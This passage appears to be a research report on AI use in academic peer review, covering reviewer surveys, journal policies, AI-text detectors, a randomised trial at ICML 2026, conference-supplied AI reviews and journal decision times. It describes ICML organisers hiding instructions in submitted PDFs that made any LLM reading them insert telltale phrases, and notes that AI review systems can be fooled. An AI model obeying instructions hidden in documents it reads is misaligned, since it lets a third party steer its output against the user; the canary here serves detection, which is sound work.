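| Requesting a review based on part of the paper | 6 |
| Requesting a review based on the whole paper | 6 |

The number who had AI write the review may be higher than this, because IOP Publishing does not permit AI-written reports and people are reluctant to admit to breaking a rule, according to Feetham-Walker's *How is AI used in peer review* (2025). Respondents were also less relaxed about AI when they imagined themselves as the author. 57% would be unhappy if a reviewer used AI to write a report on their paper, and 42% would be unhappy even if the reviewer only used it to add to the report.

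### Confidentiality and other rules

Journals send manuscripts to reviewers in confidence. If a reviewer pastes one into a public chatbot, the company that runs the chatbot may store the text or train a future model on it. Elsevier therefore tells reviewers not to upload the manuscript or their own report, which usually describes the unpublished findings. It also tells them not to use generative AI in the scientific assessment, according to Manusights (2026), a company that sells manuscript reviews. Springer Nature also bars uploads and requires people to make and verify the judgements.

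Other journals have different rules. Of the top 100 medical journals, 46 ban AI in peer review and 32 allow limited use, for example if the reviewer discloses it, according to AJMC's *How Medical Journals Are Grappling With AI in Peer Review*. The other 22 give no guidance. The rules also keep changing. The website JournalMetrics (2026) cites an analysis in which about a quarter of high-impact journals revised their policies on AI in peer review between March and August 2025. A researcher who reviews for three journals may have to follow three different rules and check them again before each review.

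Outside the leading journals, guidance is scarcer. Silverchair, the company that owns ScholarOne, also reports that 53% of reviewers use AI, and says most of them do so without any guidance from the publisher. NISO's *New Report Highlights Trends and Challenges in Peer Review* (2026) adds that most journals offer reviewers no guidance on AI.

Confidentiality is a good reason to keep manuscripts out of ordinary chatbots, but a weaker reason to ban AI altogether, because some providers promise not to train on what users enter and to limit how long they keep it. A reviewer with a powerful enough computer can also run a model without sending the text anywhere. It is harder to determine whether using an LLM makes the review worse.

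### How AI changes a review

Gartenberg and colleagues studied reviews as well as submissions at Organization Science. They ran the AI detector Pangram on 10,389 reviews that 2,519 reviewers had written since January 2021. These were the 79% of reviews that reviewers entered as text instead of uploading as a PDF. By early 2026, over 30% of reviews contained some AI text, compared with more than half of submissions. The fastest-growing group was reviews that scored between 30% and 70% for AI text.

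The editors then compared each review with other reviews of the same paper and with the same reviewer's other reports. This controls for the difficulty of the paper and the reviewer's habits, but not for reviewers turning to AI when they are short of time. The regressions predict that a review written entirely by AI would score 2.4 standard deviations lower on Flesch Reading Ease than one with no AI text. It would also focus more on theory (by 0.25 standard deviations) and less on data (by 0.28), and be about the same length.

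AI-written reviews were also more alike. Those that scored over 70% covered a narrower range of topics than reviews with no AI text, so an editor who receives two of them may learn little from the second.

The Flesch formula is as crude for reviews as it is for abstracts. The measure of topics is also crude, because it counts words and treats "framework" and "mechanism" as signs of theory. An LLM that polishes a review may add such words without changing the reviewer's criticisms. If reviewers really are writing less about data, that is unfortunate, because the faults in formulaic papers and agent-run analyses are usually in how the authors chose and analysed their data.

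The editors found that AI-written reviews had no detectable effect on decisions. Papers with entirely AI-written reviews were 3 to 5 percentage points more likely to be rejected than papers whose reviews had no AI text, but the margin of error is about 12 points either way. The true effect could be zero or large enough to matter to authors. Gartenberg and colleagues think editors are probably ignoring these reviews and relying on their own judgement or on the other reviewers. If so, the decisions are sound, but the editors are doing work that reviewers should have done.

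### A randomised trial of a ban

The best evidence on whether a ban improves reviews comes from a randomised trial at ICML 2026, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, which reviews full papers as journals do. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) ran the trial with the organisers and describe it in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*. Some reviewers were barred from using LLMs at any stage. Others could use one to understand the paper and related work and to polish text they had written themselves, but not to judge the paper, list its strengths and weaknesses or draft the review.

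Authors insisted on the ban for 7,041 papers. The organisers moved a random 10% of the remaining 16,877 to the ban. The table compares the papers they moved with the ones that stayed under limited permission. Area chairs, who do the work of a journal editor, rated the reviews.

| | Ban | Limited permission |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 1,686 | 15,191 |
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
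| Reviewers' average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Average length of review, in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 |
| Area chairs' rating (−2.5 to 2.5) | −0.05 | 0.03 |

The policy made no significant difference to acceptance, average scores or average confidence. Reviews written under limited permission were about 40 words (7%) longer, and area chairs rated them slightly higher. The extra length may explain part of the higher rating, since the difference in ratings halved when the researchers adjusted for length. In an earlier experiment at another conference, evaluators preferred reviews that researchers had padded without adding anything useful.

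Papers under limited permission could also have reviewers who were working under the ban, which makes the two groups of papers more alike. The researchers therefore ran another comparison, in which they randomly assigned 1,920 reviewers who were happy to work under either policy to one of the two. They compared these reviewers' reviews on 940 papers that had at least one reviewer from each group. Reviewers with permission again wrote slightly more, by about 5.5%. The two groups' scores and confidence were almost identical, and this time so were the area chairs' ratings. There is therefore fairly good evidence that permission makes reviews longer, but only weak evidence that it makes them better.

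### Why the trial doesn't measure AI use

The organisers could not make reviewers follow the policy they were assigned. In an anonymous survey after reviewing had ended, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had used an LLM anyway. Among those with limited permission, 91.5% said they had used one, and 36.5% admitted to at least one use that the policy explicitly forbade. For example, 15% had asked an LLM to identify a paper's strengths or weaknesses, and 16% had used one to draft an outline or parts of the review.

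These figures are probably too low. The survey excluded anyone the conference had caught breaking the rules, and it over-represented reviewers who had won the conference's top award. The researchers also ran Pangram on 500 reviews from each randomly assigned group. It classified 48% of reviews under the ban as human-written, compared with 35% under limited permission. By this measure, the ban raised the share of human-written reviews by only about 13 percentage points.

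The trial therefore compares a group in which many people used AI with a group in which somewhat more did. An effect of AI use would look much smaller in such a comparison than it really is:

effect of using AI ≈ effect of the policy ÷ share of reviewers whose behaviour the policy changed

In the comparison of reviewers, the margin of error for the average score was about 0.07 points. If the policy changed the behaviour of 13 reviewers in 100, using AI could have raised or lowered their scores by about half a point on a six-point scale (0.07 ÷ 0.13) without the trial detecting it. If the policy changed the behaviour of 69 in 100, as the survey suggests, the undetected effect could be only about 0.1 points. The survey figure is probably too high, though, because many respondents had chosen their own policy.

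The trial still shows organisers what happens if a conference announces a ban. At ICML 2026, a ban barely affected the outcome for authors. But the trial provides little evidence about reviews that an LLM wrote in full, because both policies prohibited them.

A ban at cancer journals had a similar result. *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, by Evanko and Di Natale, analysed 29,544 reviews for ten journals of the American Association for Cancer Research. After the journals banned generative AI in peer review in late 2023, the number of reviews with detected AI text fell from 46 to 34, then began rising again. The paper describes the fall as more than 50%, but its figures give 26%. In 2024 the detector found AI text in 4.8% of reviews, and editors rated those reviews slightly lower.

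Many of the ICML reviewers who broke the rules blamed their workload or said they were unsure what the rules allowed. Banning AI does not reduce the workload, but clearer examples of acceptable use would probably prevent some of the violations.

### Whether AI makes reviewers faster

At ICML, 76% of the reviewers who used an LLM said it had saved them time, and 12.5% said it had taken them more time. But journal records do not show that reviewers who use AI return reports sooner. Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues, in *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, studied reviews for 13 JAMA Network journals between September 2023 and May 2025. Reviewers who disclosed using AI took an average of 12.6 days, compared with 11.8 days for other reviewers. Editors rated the two groups' reviews about the same, according to HighWire Press' *AI and Peer Review*, a report from the congress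 where Perlis and colleagues presented the study.

The difference of 0.8 days is small, since individual times typically varied by about eight days. The comparison is also weak. Fewer than 1% of reviewers disclosed AI use, even at the journal where disclosure was most common. Because the journals' guidance forbids AI use, reviewers who disclosed it are an unusual group, and the comparison group includes those who used AI without saying so.

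AI could also save reviewers hours of unpaid work without getting authors a decision any sooner. A reviewer may take two weeks to submit a report that takes six hours to write, mostly because they don't start right away. If an LLM cuts the six hours to four, the reviewer may still submit the report on the same day.

### Catching reviewers who break the rules

Several conferences and publishers, including Taylor & Francis, allow reviewers to use an LLM only to polish what they have written. This matches what most reviewers say they do, but the rule is very hard to enforce. In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) tested AI-text detectors on conference reviews from 2017 or earlier, which people must have written without LLMs, and on versions that LLMs had polished or written from scratch.

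| Type of review | Pangram labels it AI-written | GPTZero labels it AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Human, unaided | 0% | 1% |
| Human, polished by an LLM | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| Written by an LLM from a reviewer's key points | 92.6% | 89.4% |
| Written by an LLM from the paper and basic instructions | 97.0% | 96.0% |

Both detectors can also label a text as mixed, which the table does not count as AI-written. Even so, about one polished review in 30 looks like a violation. At ICML, about 34,000 reviews came from reviewers with limited permission to use AI. If two-thirds of those reviews had only been polished, Pangram would have wrongly flagged about 700 of them as AI-written.

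The risk is greater for reviewers who write careless prompts. Saha and colleagues found that LLMs sometimes add new criticisms to a review when the prompt includes the paper, doesn't say to preserve the content, or sets a generous word limit. Pangram labelled about 20% of such reviews as AI-written. These reviewers have broken the rule, perhaps without knowing it.

The results also cast doubt on a widely reported claim by Pangram's makers that 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026 were fully AI-generated. If a reviewer reads a paper, notes its main problems and has an LLM write them up, the review will almost always get the same label as one from a reviewer who never opened the paper.

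A total ban is easier to enforce in one respect, because Pangram did not flag any of the reviews written without AI. But it classified 75% of those polished with AI as human, so most reviewers who broke the ban this way would not be caught. Reviewers can also hide AI use with software that rewrites text to sound human. This cut the share of fully AI-written reviews that Pangram labelled AI-written from 100% to 45%, though Pangram labelled most of the rest as mixed.

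ICML's organisers hid instructions in the PDF of each paper under the ban instead of using a detector. The instructions told an LLM to include in its output two phrases chosen at random from about 170,000. If both phrases appeared in a review, somebody had almost certainly given the paper to an LLM. The organisers estimated the chance of one or more false matches among the 53,000 reviews at about 1 in 10,000, and they checked every case by hand. They found that 398 reviewers who were also authors had broken the ban, and rejected 497 of their papers.

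The trap rarely flags an innocent reviewer, but it misses most violations. It flagged about 1.5% of the reviews under the ban, although at least 22.5% of the reviewers had used an LLM. It can't catch reviewers who use an LLM to polish a review without uploading the paper, or who delete the odd phrases, and some survey respondents thought newer models could already avoid it.

*Now Is the Time for AI in Peer Review* (2026), by Elena Vicario of Frontiers, calls for practical guidance on where reviewers may and may not use AI. Common rules would help reviewers who want to comply. But some ICML respondents argued that rules nobody can enforce "punish honest reviewers while doing nothing about bad actors", and many wanted organisers instead to hold reviewers responsible for what they submit.

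Judging a text by its errors, rather than by whether an LLM wrote it, is more practical for reviews than for papers. Authors know their own work and have good reason to point out when a review criticizes an experiment they never ran or cites a reference that doesn't exist. The editor can then check the complaint against the manuscript without working out who or what wrote the review. Authors are much less likely to complain about a review that is too kind, so the editor would still have to notice when a reviewer, with or without an LLM, has missed a serious fault.

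## AI reviews supplied by journals and conferences

When reviewers privately use an LLM, the editor doesn't know which model they chose or what they asked it to do. A journal or conference that runs the LLM itself can choose the model, test the instructions, label the result as AI-written and let authors reply. Several journals and conferences have tried this since 2024, either adding an AI review to the human ones or giving AI comments to reviewers and authors.

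### How the AAAI-26 system worked

AAAI-26 was the first major conference to supply an AI review of every paper that reached full review. It received more than 30,000 submissions, about twice as many as the year before, and needed over 28,000 people to review them and oversee the reviewing. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* describes how the organisers supplied AI reviews for the 22,977 papers that passed the first checks.

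Each paper also had at least two human reviewers at this stage, and the AI did not replace any of them. The AI review contained no score or recommendation. Committee members could read it alongside the human reviews when choosing which papers advanced to a second phase, and authors whose papers advanced could reply to it.

The system used GPT-5, OpenAI's best available model in autumn 2025. Simply asking an LLM to review a paper tends to produce a poor review, so the organisers split the job into steps. Software first turned each PDF into text that preserved the equations and tables, because the model had misread some of them in the original. GPT-5 then examined five aspects of the paper in turn:

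- story: whether the paper fills a real gap and its evidence supports the main claim
- presentation: whether the paper is clear and well organised
- evaluations: whether the experiments, comparisons and statistics are adequate
- correctness: whether the equations, proofs, algorithms, figures and tables are right
- significance: how the work compares with earlier published research

The model could write and run code to check the paper's calculations when assessing evaluations and correctness. It could search the web when assessing significance, with instructions to rely only on published work. It then drafted a review, checked the draft against the paper for unsupported claims, and wrote a final version.

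The organisers ran 30% of the papers through the five main steps and inspected the results before processing the rest. Afterwards a second OpenAI model, o4-mini, checked the reviews for offensive language, bias, missing sections and anything that revealed the authors' identities, and the organisers read the reviews it flagged. They also checked the references in 100 randomly chosen reviews. All 1,356 references were to real works, though one gave the wrong venue. LLMs make far more errors when they write references from memory.

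GPT-5 produced all the reviews in less than a day. At under a dollar a paper, the computing cost less than $23,000 in total.

### Errors planted in papers

To test how well the system caught errors, the organisers took 120 papers from the previous year's conference and had a newer model, GPT-5.4, create 783 altered versions, each with one planted error. They compared the full system's reviews with those produced by a single instruction to review the paper, using another LLM to decide whether each review had identified the planted error.

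| Type of error | Altered papers | Caught with a single instruction | Caught by the full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 153 | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 173 | 42% | 57% |
| Evaluations | 159 | 52% | 75% |
| Correctness | 144 | 61% | 76% |
| Significance | 154 | 26% | 45% |
| All | 783 | 43% | 64% |

The extra steps helped, but the full system still missed more than a third of the errors. It did worst on significance, partly because the final review left out some errors the model had already found. The significance step caught 53% of these errors, but the final review mentioned only 45%.

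The test has other limits. An LLM invented the errors, which may be easier to spot than the mistakes authors really make. The scoring ignored false criticisms, so a system that criticized every part of a paper would have done well. No human reviewers took the test, so it is unclear whether they would have scored above or below 64%.

### What authors and reviewers thought

The organisers' survey received 2,009 responses about AI reviews and 3,825 about human reviews. Respondents rated statements about each review on a five-point scale from −2 to 2. The AI reviews did better on six of the nine measures used for both. Their largest leads were in identifying technical errors (0.67 points) and raising points the respondent had not considered (0.61).

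The AI reviews did worse on the other three measures. Respondents thought they made too much of minor issues (by 0.38 points), contained more technical errors (0.22) and offered more wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11). The AI reviews were better at finding errors but also made more of them, perhaps because a reviewer who makes more technical criticisms will tend to do both.

Overall, 54% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20% did not. Among reviewers and senior committee members, 47% said the AI had found problems that a person would have struggled to catch, and 49% said it had missed points that a person would probably have caught. Only 14% said it had changed their view of the paper.

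The respondents were volunteers who knew which reviews were AI-written. Authors preferred the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did, but they sent only 575 responses about them, although 22,977 papers had one. The pilot also can't show whether AI reviews lead to better decisions, because every paper had one, which left no comparison group. It didn't save reviewers any work, and some respondents complained that the AI reviews were so long that they created more.

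### AI and human reviews of papers in Nature journals

People who rate a whole review may be rewarding its length and polish. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, instead had specialists judge each criticism separately. They chose 82 papers from Nature and its sister journals, 73 of them from Nature Communications. For each paper, the journal had published the reviewers' reports and the authors had posted the version the reviewers read.

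Three models from late 2025, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, reviewed the same versions. They could open the supplementary files and the authors' code, and they could search the web except for the publisher's sites. Each could make at most five criticisms of a paper.

Forty-five scientists then spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms from the human and AI reviews of papers in their own fields. They judged whether each criticism was correct, how significant the correct ones were, and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for those with at least some significance. They picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper for comparison. The last column of the table gives the share of criticisms that were correct, highly significant and well supported.

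| Reviewer | Correct | Average significance (0 to 2) | Enough evidence | Good on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

GPT-5.2 scored higher than the best human reviewer on the combined measure, and the other two models did not differ significantly from that reviewer. All three models made more incorrect criticisms than the best human, but their correct criticisms were more often important. GPT-5.2 and Claude also supported their correct criticisms better, which is less surprising because their instructions required them to back each criticism with quotations.

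However, the combined measure favours short reviews. Human reviewers made 8.8 criticisms per paper on average, some of them about typos or style, while the AI reviewers made 4.2. In absolute numbers, 544 ratings of the best humans' criticisms were good on all three counts, compared with 259 for GPT-5.2. The best human reviewer therefore gave authors about twice as many good criticisms as GPT-5.2, along with more that were less important.

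When the scientists compared whole reviews, they thought GPT-5.2 matched or beat the best human reviewer on 49% of papers, and that the other models did so on about 30%. They knew which reviews came from AI, which may have biased them for or against those reviews. When two scientists rated the same criticism, they agreed on its significance only 60% of the time.

Kim and colleagues used an LLM to do the rating so that they could test newer models without another 469 hours of work. Newer models were not consistently better. GPT-5.4's criticisms were good more often than GPT-5.2's (94% against 89%), but they covered fewer of the good points that human reviewers had made (27% against 32%). When GPT-5.4 could make up to 15 criticisms instead of five, it covered 42% of those points with no loss of quality. The limit of five in the main study may therefore have hidden some of what the AI reviewers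 could do.

In their written comments, the scientists most often complained that the models lacked knowledge of what is normal in a field. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle-physics paper for not publishing enough detail for outsiders to reproduce the analysis. The specialist replied that CERN keeps this information internally and that nobody expects authors to release it. The models also often said that something was missing when the paper contained it. Claude Opus 4.5 said that a study of future air pollution ignored a known bias in climate models, although the paper described a procedure to correct it.

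The AI reviews were praised most often for checking statistics and methods, and next most often for reading the authors' code. One scientist admitted not reading code regularly because it takes so long.

### Why overlap between reviewers matters

Editors ask several people to review a paper partly because each notices different things. To test whether AI reviewers also notice different things, Kim and colleagues paired each criticism in one review with each criticism in another review of the same paper. They counted a match if both criticisms made the same complaint about the same part of the paper. The pairs matched 21.0% of the time when both reviewers were AI, compared with 3.1% when both were human.

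Part of this gap arises because the AI reviews were shorter. If 3.1% of the 8.8 points in a typical human review match a given point, that point has 0.27 matches on average. For AI reviews, 21.0% of 4.2 points gives 0.88 matches. By this rough measure, AI reviewers repeat one another about three times as much as human reviewers do, rather than seven times.

Replacing one human reviewer with an AI reviewer would only slightly reduce the variety of a panel's criticisms. An AI reviewer raised 27% of the points that a given human reviewer made, and a second human raised 26%. About a quarter of the AI criticisms matched nothing that any human had said, and 82% of those were correct. Replacing the whole panel would reduce variety more. Three AI reviewers together commented on 83% of the things that human reviewers had criticised, but made only 46% of the same criticisms.

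Overlap between reviews can also mislead an editor. A flaw that three people find independently is probably real, but three LLMs trained on much the same text may report the same flaw because they all made the same mistake. Human reviewers who all read one AI review before writing their own can repeat its mistakes too.

Bhargava, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Fire with Fire*, work out when this would matter. They propose, in the journal Management Science, that a journal should run an AI review of every submission and let the authors answer it or withdraw. Human reviewers would then receive the paper, the AI review and the authors' answer. In a simplified form of their model, the error in the panel's average judgement of a paper is

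error = w² × A + (1 − w)² × H ÷ m

where w is the weight that reviewers give the AI review, A is the AI's error, H is the error of a single human reviewer and m is the number of human reviewers. (Error here means variance, the average squared distance from the paper's true quality.) Adding reviewers shrinks the second part of the sum but not the first, because they all share the AI's mistakes.

In one example from Bhargava and colleagues, three reviewers without AI have an error of 0.476. Two reviewers who split the same total hours and give an AI review a weight of 20% have an error of 0.463, even though the AI alone is less accurate than any of the three humans. In this example, the small gain disappears if the reviewers give the AI review a weight of less than about 15% or more than about 31%. The numbers are invented, and nobody knows what weight real reviewers would give. Bhargava and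 colleagues want journals to run experiments to find out, which they can't do when reviewers use LLMs privately.

### Feedback to reviewers

An LLM can also comment on the human reviews. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul et al., 2025) describes a randomised trial of this at ICLR 2025. The system used Claude Sonnet 3.5 (June 2024) to look for vague criticisms, questions that the submission already answered and unprofessional remarks.

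An hour after a reviewer submitted a report, two copies of the model each drafted suggestions. Further steps merged the two lists, removed mistaken or petty suggestions and formatted the rest. The system sent the feedback to the reviewer only if it passed four automatic tests, one of which blocked feedback that merely repeated the reviewer's words. Authors and other reviewers never saw the feedback, and the reviewer could ignore it. Each review took about a minute to process and cost around 50 cents.

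The organisers randomly selected about half of the 44,831 reviews for AI feedback, and 18,946 received it. Reviewers revised 26.6% of these, compared with 9.4% in the control group, so the feedback led to revisions in roughly one in six reviews. Reviewers who revised after receiving feedback added 80 words on average. Researchers who didn't know which version came first found the revised reviews clearer and more informative, though some of this preference may be due to their greater length.

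The average effect across all the selected reviews was much smaller, at 14 extra words. The feedback also gave reviewers slightly more work, so any benefit was in quality, not time. In *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) surveyed and interviewed ICLR reviewers, who welcomed help with clarity but resisted suggestions that challenged their judgement.

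### Feedback to authors before they submit

Authors can use AI comments on their own papers without raising confidentiality concerns. Wu (2026), in *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?*, calls this a more ethical use of AI reviewing for now, while conferences still disagree about whether to allow AI in peer review. In computer architecture, for example, one leading conference bans it and another allows it if reviewers disclose their use.

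Google built the Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) to give authors automated feedback on their papers, and first offered it at STOC 2026, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. Google Research's *Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists* reports that the tool ran on an advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and found errors in calculation and logic. In *ICML Experimental Program using Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT)*, Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues report that 94% of participants found the feedback helpful and 85% said it made their paper clearer.

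ICML then ran the same programme from 14 to 26 January 2026. Authors received comments on about 4,500 papers, typically within half an hour, and nobody involved in reviewing could see them. Among authors who answered a survey, 35.4% of those with theoretical results said the tool had found a significant gap that took more than an hour to fix, according to NeurIPS. Of those with experimental results, 31% said it had prompted them to run new experiments. NeurIPS and ICLR have since offered the tool to their own authors.

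These authors volunteered, and there was no comparison group, so the percentages probably overstate what the average author would gain. But they described specific repairs, which is better evidence than a general rating of "helpful". The results also look much stronger than the small effect in the arXiv trial, perhaps because ICML's authors had asked for the comments and faced a deadline, and the tool was newer. If an author fixes a faulty proof before submitting, reviewers don't have to find the fault, and the AI plays no part in the acceptance decision.

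### NEJM AI's fast track

NEJM AI, a journal from the publisher of the New England Journal of Medicine, uses both AI and human reviews to assess selected papers within seven days. The editors described the process in a November 2025 editorial and published their prompts and the AI's responses in an appendix, according to Scalene (2025), a newsletter on AI in peer review.

One review process used GPT-5 and Gemini Pro as first reviewers of clinical trials, according to HighWire Press. The models caught some flaws that human reviewers had missed, such as implausible justifications for the number of patients and incomplete descriptions of how researchers had assigned patients to treatments. They were poor at distinguishing serious flaws in a trial's methods from simple omissions in the report.

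The editors chose the papers and presumably gave them priority, which may explain the fast seven-day turnaround as much as the AI does. A journal can't give priority to every paper it receives.

### Objections and replies

An LLM can't be held accountable for a bad review. At the 2025 congress on peer review in Chicago, Ana Marušić argued that reviewing must remain a human responsibility. AAAI's organisers and Bhargava and colleagues respond to this concern by forbidding the AI to recommend a decision and letting authors challenge what it writes. These safeguards work only if editors form their own judgments. At AAAI, few committee members said the AI review had changed their minds, which suggests that they did not simply defer to it, but also that most of the reviews made little difference to them.

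Journals can address concerns about confidentiality through agreements with AI providers. AAAI's organisers had an agreement under which OpenAI did not store the papers or the reviews. Small journals may struggle to negotiate such terms, but a publisher could negotiate them for all its journals at once.

Ananya (2026) reports in *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* that AI review systems can also be misled. AAAI's organisers kept their exact prompts secret to make their system harder to mislead.

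Conservatism is harder to deal with. In an article for Nature that Scalene summarises, Giorgio Gilestro argues that AI can help check routine research but can't recognise work that questions the principles of a field. The evidence from AAAI is consistent with this. The system was worst at finding errors about significance, and the most common complaint in written comments was that it judged novelty and importance badly. The high significance scores in the study of Nature papers don't contradict this, because they measure the importance of the AI's criticisms, not its ability to recognise important papers.

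In Rethinking Clinical Trials' *New Podcast Episode Provides an Editor's Perspective on the Role of AI* (2026), Perlis, the editor of JAMA+AI, likewise expects AI to help with rote checks, such as whether researchers followed their analysis plan, but wants people to judge whether the work is innovative. People have biases, though. Shen et al. (2026) found that open-source LLMs were too inaccurate to replace reviewers but showed almost no bias related to authors' institutions. An AI review without a score can't reject an unusual paper, but a long list of minor complaints may still put off a busy editor.

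## Time from submission to decision

AAAI's AI system reviewed almost 23,000 papers in less than a day, but authors often wait months for a journal's decision. No published study isolates AI's effect on how long journals take. The only evidence is a few records of waiting times, which changed for several reasons at once.

### The parts of the wait

*Review and Publication Times and Reporting Across Journals on Health Policy* (Phillips and Horn, 2025) collected the waiting times that 57 journals publish on their websites. The median was 10 days for a first decision without review, about 60 days for a first decision with review and 198 days for a final decision. Journals differ in which figures they publish, so the gaps between these medians are only a rough guide, but they suggest that revision and later rounds of review can take longer than the first round.

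| Stage | How AI could shorten it | How extra submissions lengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical checks | Software checks files, figures and references in minutes | Staff chase more missing items and settle more flags |
| First editorial decision | Software checks whether the paper fits the journal and summarises it | Editors have more papers to read |
| Finding reviewers | Software suggests suitable people | More editors invite the same people |
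| Writing reports | Reviewers draft and polish faster | Little effect unless more papers reach reviewers |
| Revision | Authors rewrite text and rerun analyses faster | Editors and reviewers take longer to return to the paper |

Weak papers take up staff time even if an editor rejects them immediately. They tend to need more attention than other papers before they are complete enough for an editor to see, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Manuscript Submissions Are Up! That's Good, Right?* (2025).

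The clearest sign that extra submissions slow a journal comes from Cyberpsychology. When submissions jumped in 2025, its median time to a first editorial decision rose from 7 days to 10, and the share of papers that got one within ten days fell from 70% to 53%. The editors blame an increase in weak papers. They added two editors in early 2026, but decision times in the first half of that year were almost the same as in 2025.

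AI has more to offer at the later stages, but nobody has measured how many days it saves there. In JAMA Network's study, reviewers who disclosed using AI did not return their reports any sooner. Kim and colleagues report that ICML area chairs who used LLMs did so mainly to synthesize the reviews and prepare their own summaries, and this might shorten the time between the last report and the decision. During revision, an LLM can help an author rewrite a section overnight, but it can't speed up new experiments, such as those on mice.

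### Why the average can fall while authors wait longer

The American Sociological Association's *2025 Editorial Summary Table* (2026) shows how far desk rejections can pull down a journal's average time to first decision. In 2025 the American Sociological Review received 631 new manuscripts. Its editors rejected 337 without review, after an average of 1.2 weeks, and the other 294 waited an average of 13.2 weeks. The average for all of them was

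(337 × 1.2 + 294 × 13.2) ÷ 631 = 6.8 weeks

Now suppose another 300 weak papers arrive, the editors reject them all after 1.2 weeks, and the reviewed papers start to take 15 weeks. The average falls to 5.6 weeks, although every reviewed paper takes almost two weeks longer.

The editors desk-rejected 53% of the new manuscripts, so the median paper was almost certainly a desk rejection. The median time to first decision would hardly have changed if reviewers had taken twice as long. The same is true of many of the 12 development-economics journals in the World Bank's *The State of Development Journals 2026* (2026), whose editors desk-reject 74% of papers on average. Papers that go to reviewers at these journals typically wait two to five months for a first decision.

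Some journals have become faster partly by rejecting papers earlier. The editors of JACMP, a medical physics journal, report a substantial fall in the average time to first decision. *A new chapter for JACMP* gives several reasons, including a larger editorial team that screens out unsuitable papers before review. Earlier rejection lets authors try another journal sooner, but the lower average does not necessarily mean that reviews come back faster.

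Christos Petrou, an analyst of publishing speed, calls the time to first decision misleading for this reason. In comments on *Publishing Fast or Slow* (Petrou, 2024), he recommends that publishers report the time from submission to a request for revisions and to acceptance. These measures also depend on the date from which a journal starts counting. Petrou leaves out one group of Wiley journals because they count from the date the author returns a revised paper, which makes them look faster than they are.

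In *Why Slow Journal Decisions Hurt More Than We Think*, Chen, Wen and Gu analysed more than 33,000 submissions that authors had reported on a review website. Authors gave lower ratings to journals that took longer to reach a final decision, even after the researchers accounted for whether the paper was accepted.

### Finding reviewers

Editors on ScholarOne now send an average of 4.5 invitations for each review they secure, according to Silverchair. Saver's *Future of peer review* reports from the same data that they needed 2.3 in 2018. For every 100 invitations, editors wait a combined 407 days for people who decline or never answer.

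An editor who needs two reviews therefore has to send about nine invitations. If the editor sends them one after another and the wait per invitation has not changed since 2018, the time lost is:

- now: 9 × 4.07 = 37 days
- at the 2018 rate: 4.6 × 4.07 = 19 days

The 2018 figure is probably too high, because fewer people turned down invitations then. If each refusal or unanswered invitation took up as much time then as it does now, the 2018 figure would be about 14 days. Editors can also invite several people at once, which shortens the wait in both years. The calculation shows how much harder recruitment has become, but not how many days a typical author loses.

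Recruiting reviewers was getting harder before LLMs were widely used. Silverchair's *The Future of Peer Review Report* (2025) says that responses to review invitations began to worsen in 2020 and have worsened each year since. Manusights' *Manuscript Submission Pressures* cites earlier records, from 2013 to 2017, in which the number of invitations per completed review rose, although those who agreed to review took less time to write their reports.

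The number of invitations to review has slightly more than doubled since 2018, according to NISO, while the share accepted fell from 43% to 22% by 2024. These figures imply that researchers agree to about as many reviews as in 2018, but editors have to send twice as many invitations to get them. The pool of reviewers has grown by 54%, so the average reviewer agrees to about a third fewer reviews.

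AI-assisted submissions can worsen the reviewer shortage only if they reach reviewers, and many do not. Cyberpsychology's editors sent out only a few more papers in 2025 than in 2024, and needed 21 invitations for each, down from 27. Even so, of the 2,113 people they invited, 58% did not answer and 29% declined. Of those who accepted, 14% never delivered a review.

AI could help most at this stage, according to *Manuscript reviews*, an editorial in the Journal of Hip Preservation Surgery. It reports that papers in one issue took an average of 221 days from submission to acceptance. One of them took almost twice as long as papers that needed a single revision. It went through three revisions, and the editors had to invite ten people to get two useful reviews.

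Software that suggests reviewers is already common. Silverchair's *Prophy Brings Explainable Reviewer Matching to ScholarOne Manuscripts* (2026) announced that ScholarOne had added a tool in October 2026 that also gives editors the reasons for each suggestion. But Silverchair's data suggest that better suggestions of reviewers the editor doesn't know solve only part of the problem, because people are most likely to accept when they already have a relationship with the editor. When Silverchair asked reviewers why they accept, 36% named an invitation from an editor they knew and 26% named a topic they were passionate about.

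Software may be more useful for finding reviewers outside an editor's usual circle. Reviewers in East and Southeast Asia accept invitations more often than those in the US, the UK and Western Europe. Petrou points out that China's output of papers doubled between 2016 and 2022, but Western journals still tend to favour Western reviewers, whose numbers have hardly grown.

The biggest gain in speed came without AI, at Biology Open, a small journal that signs up reviewers in advance, pays them £220 per manuscript and withholds the money if a good review does not arrive on time. The journal made this the default for new submissions in March 2025. *Biology Open 2025* (Gorelick, 2026) reports that the median time to a first decision with reviews fell from 39 days in 2024 to 8 in 2025, and the time to a final decision fell from 65 days to 36.

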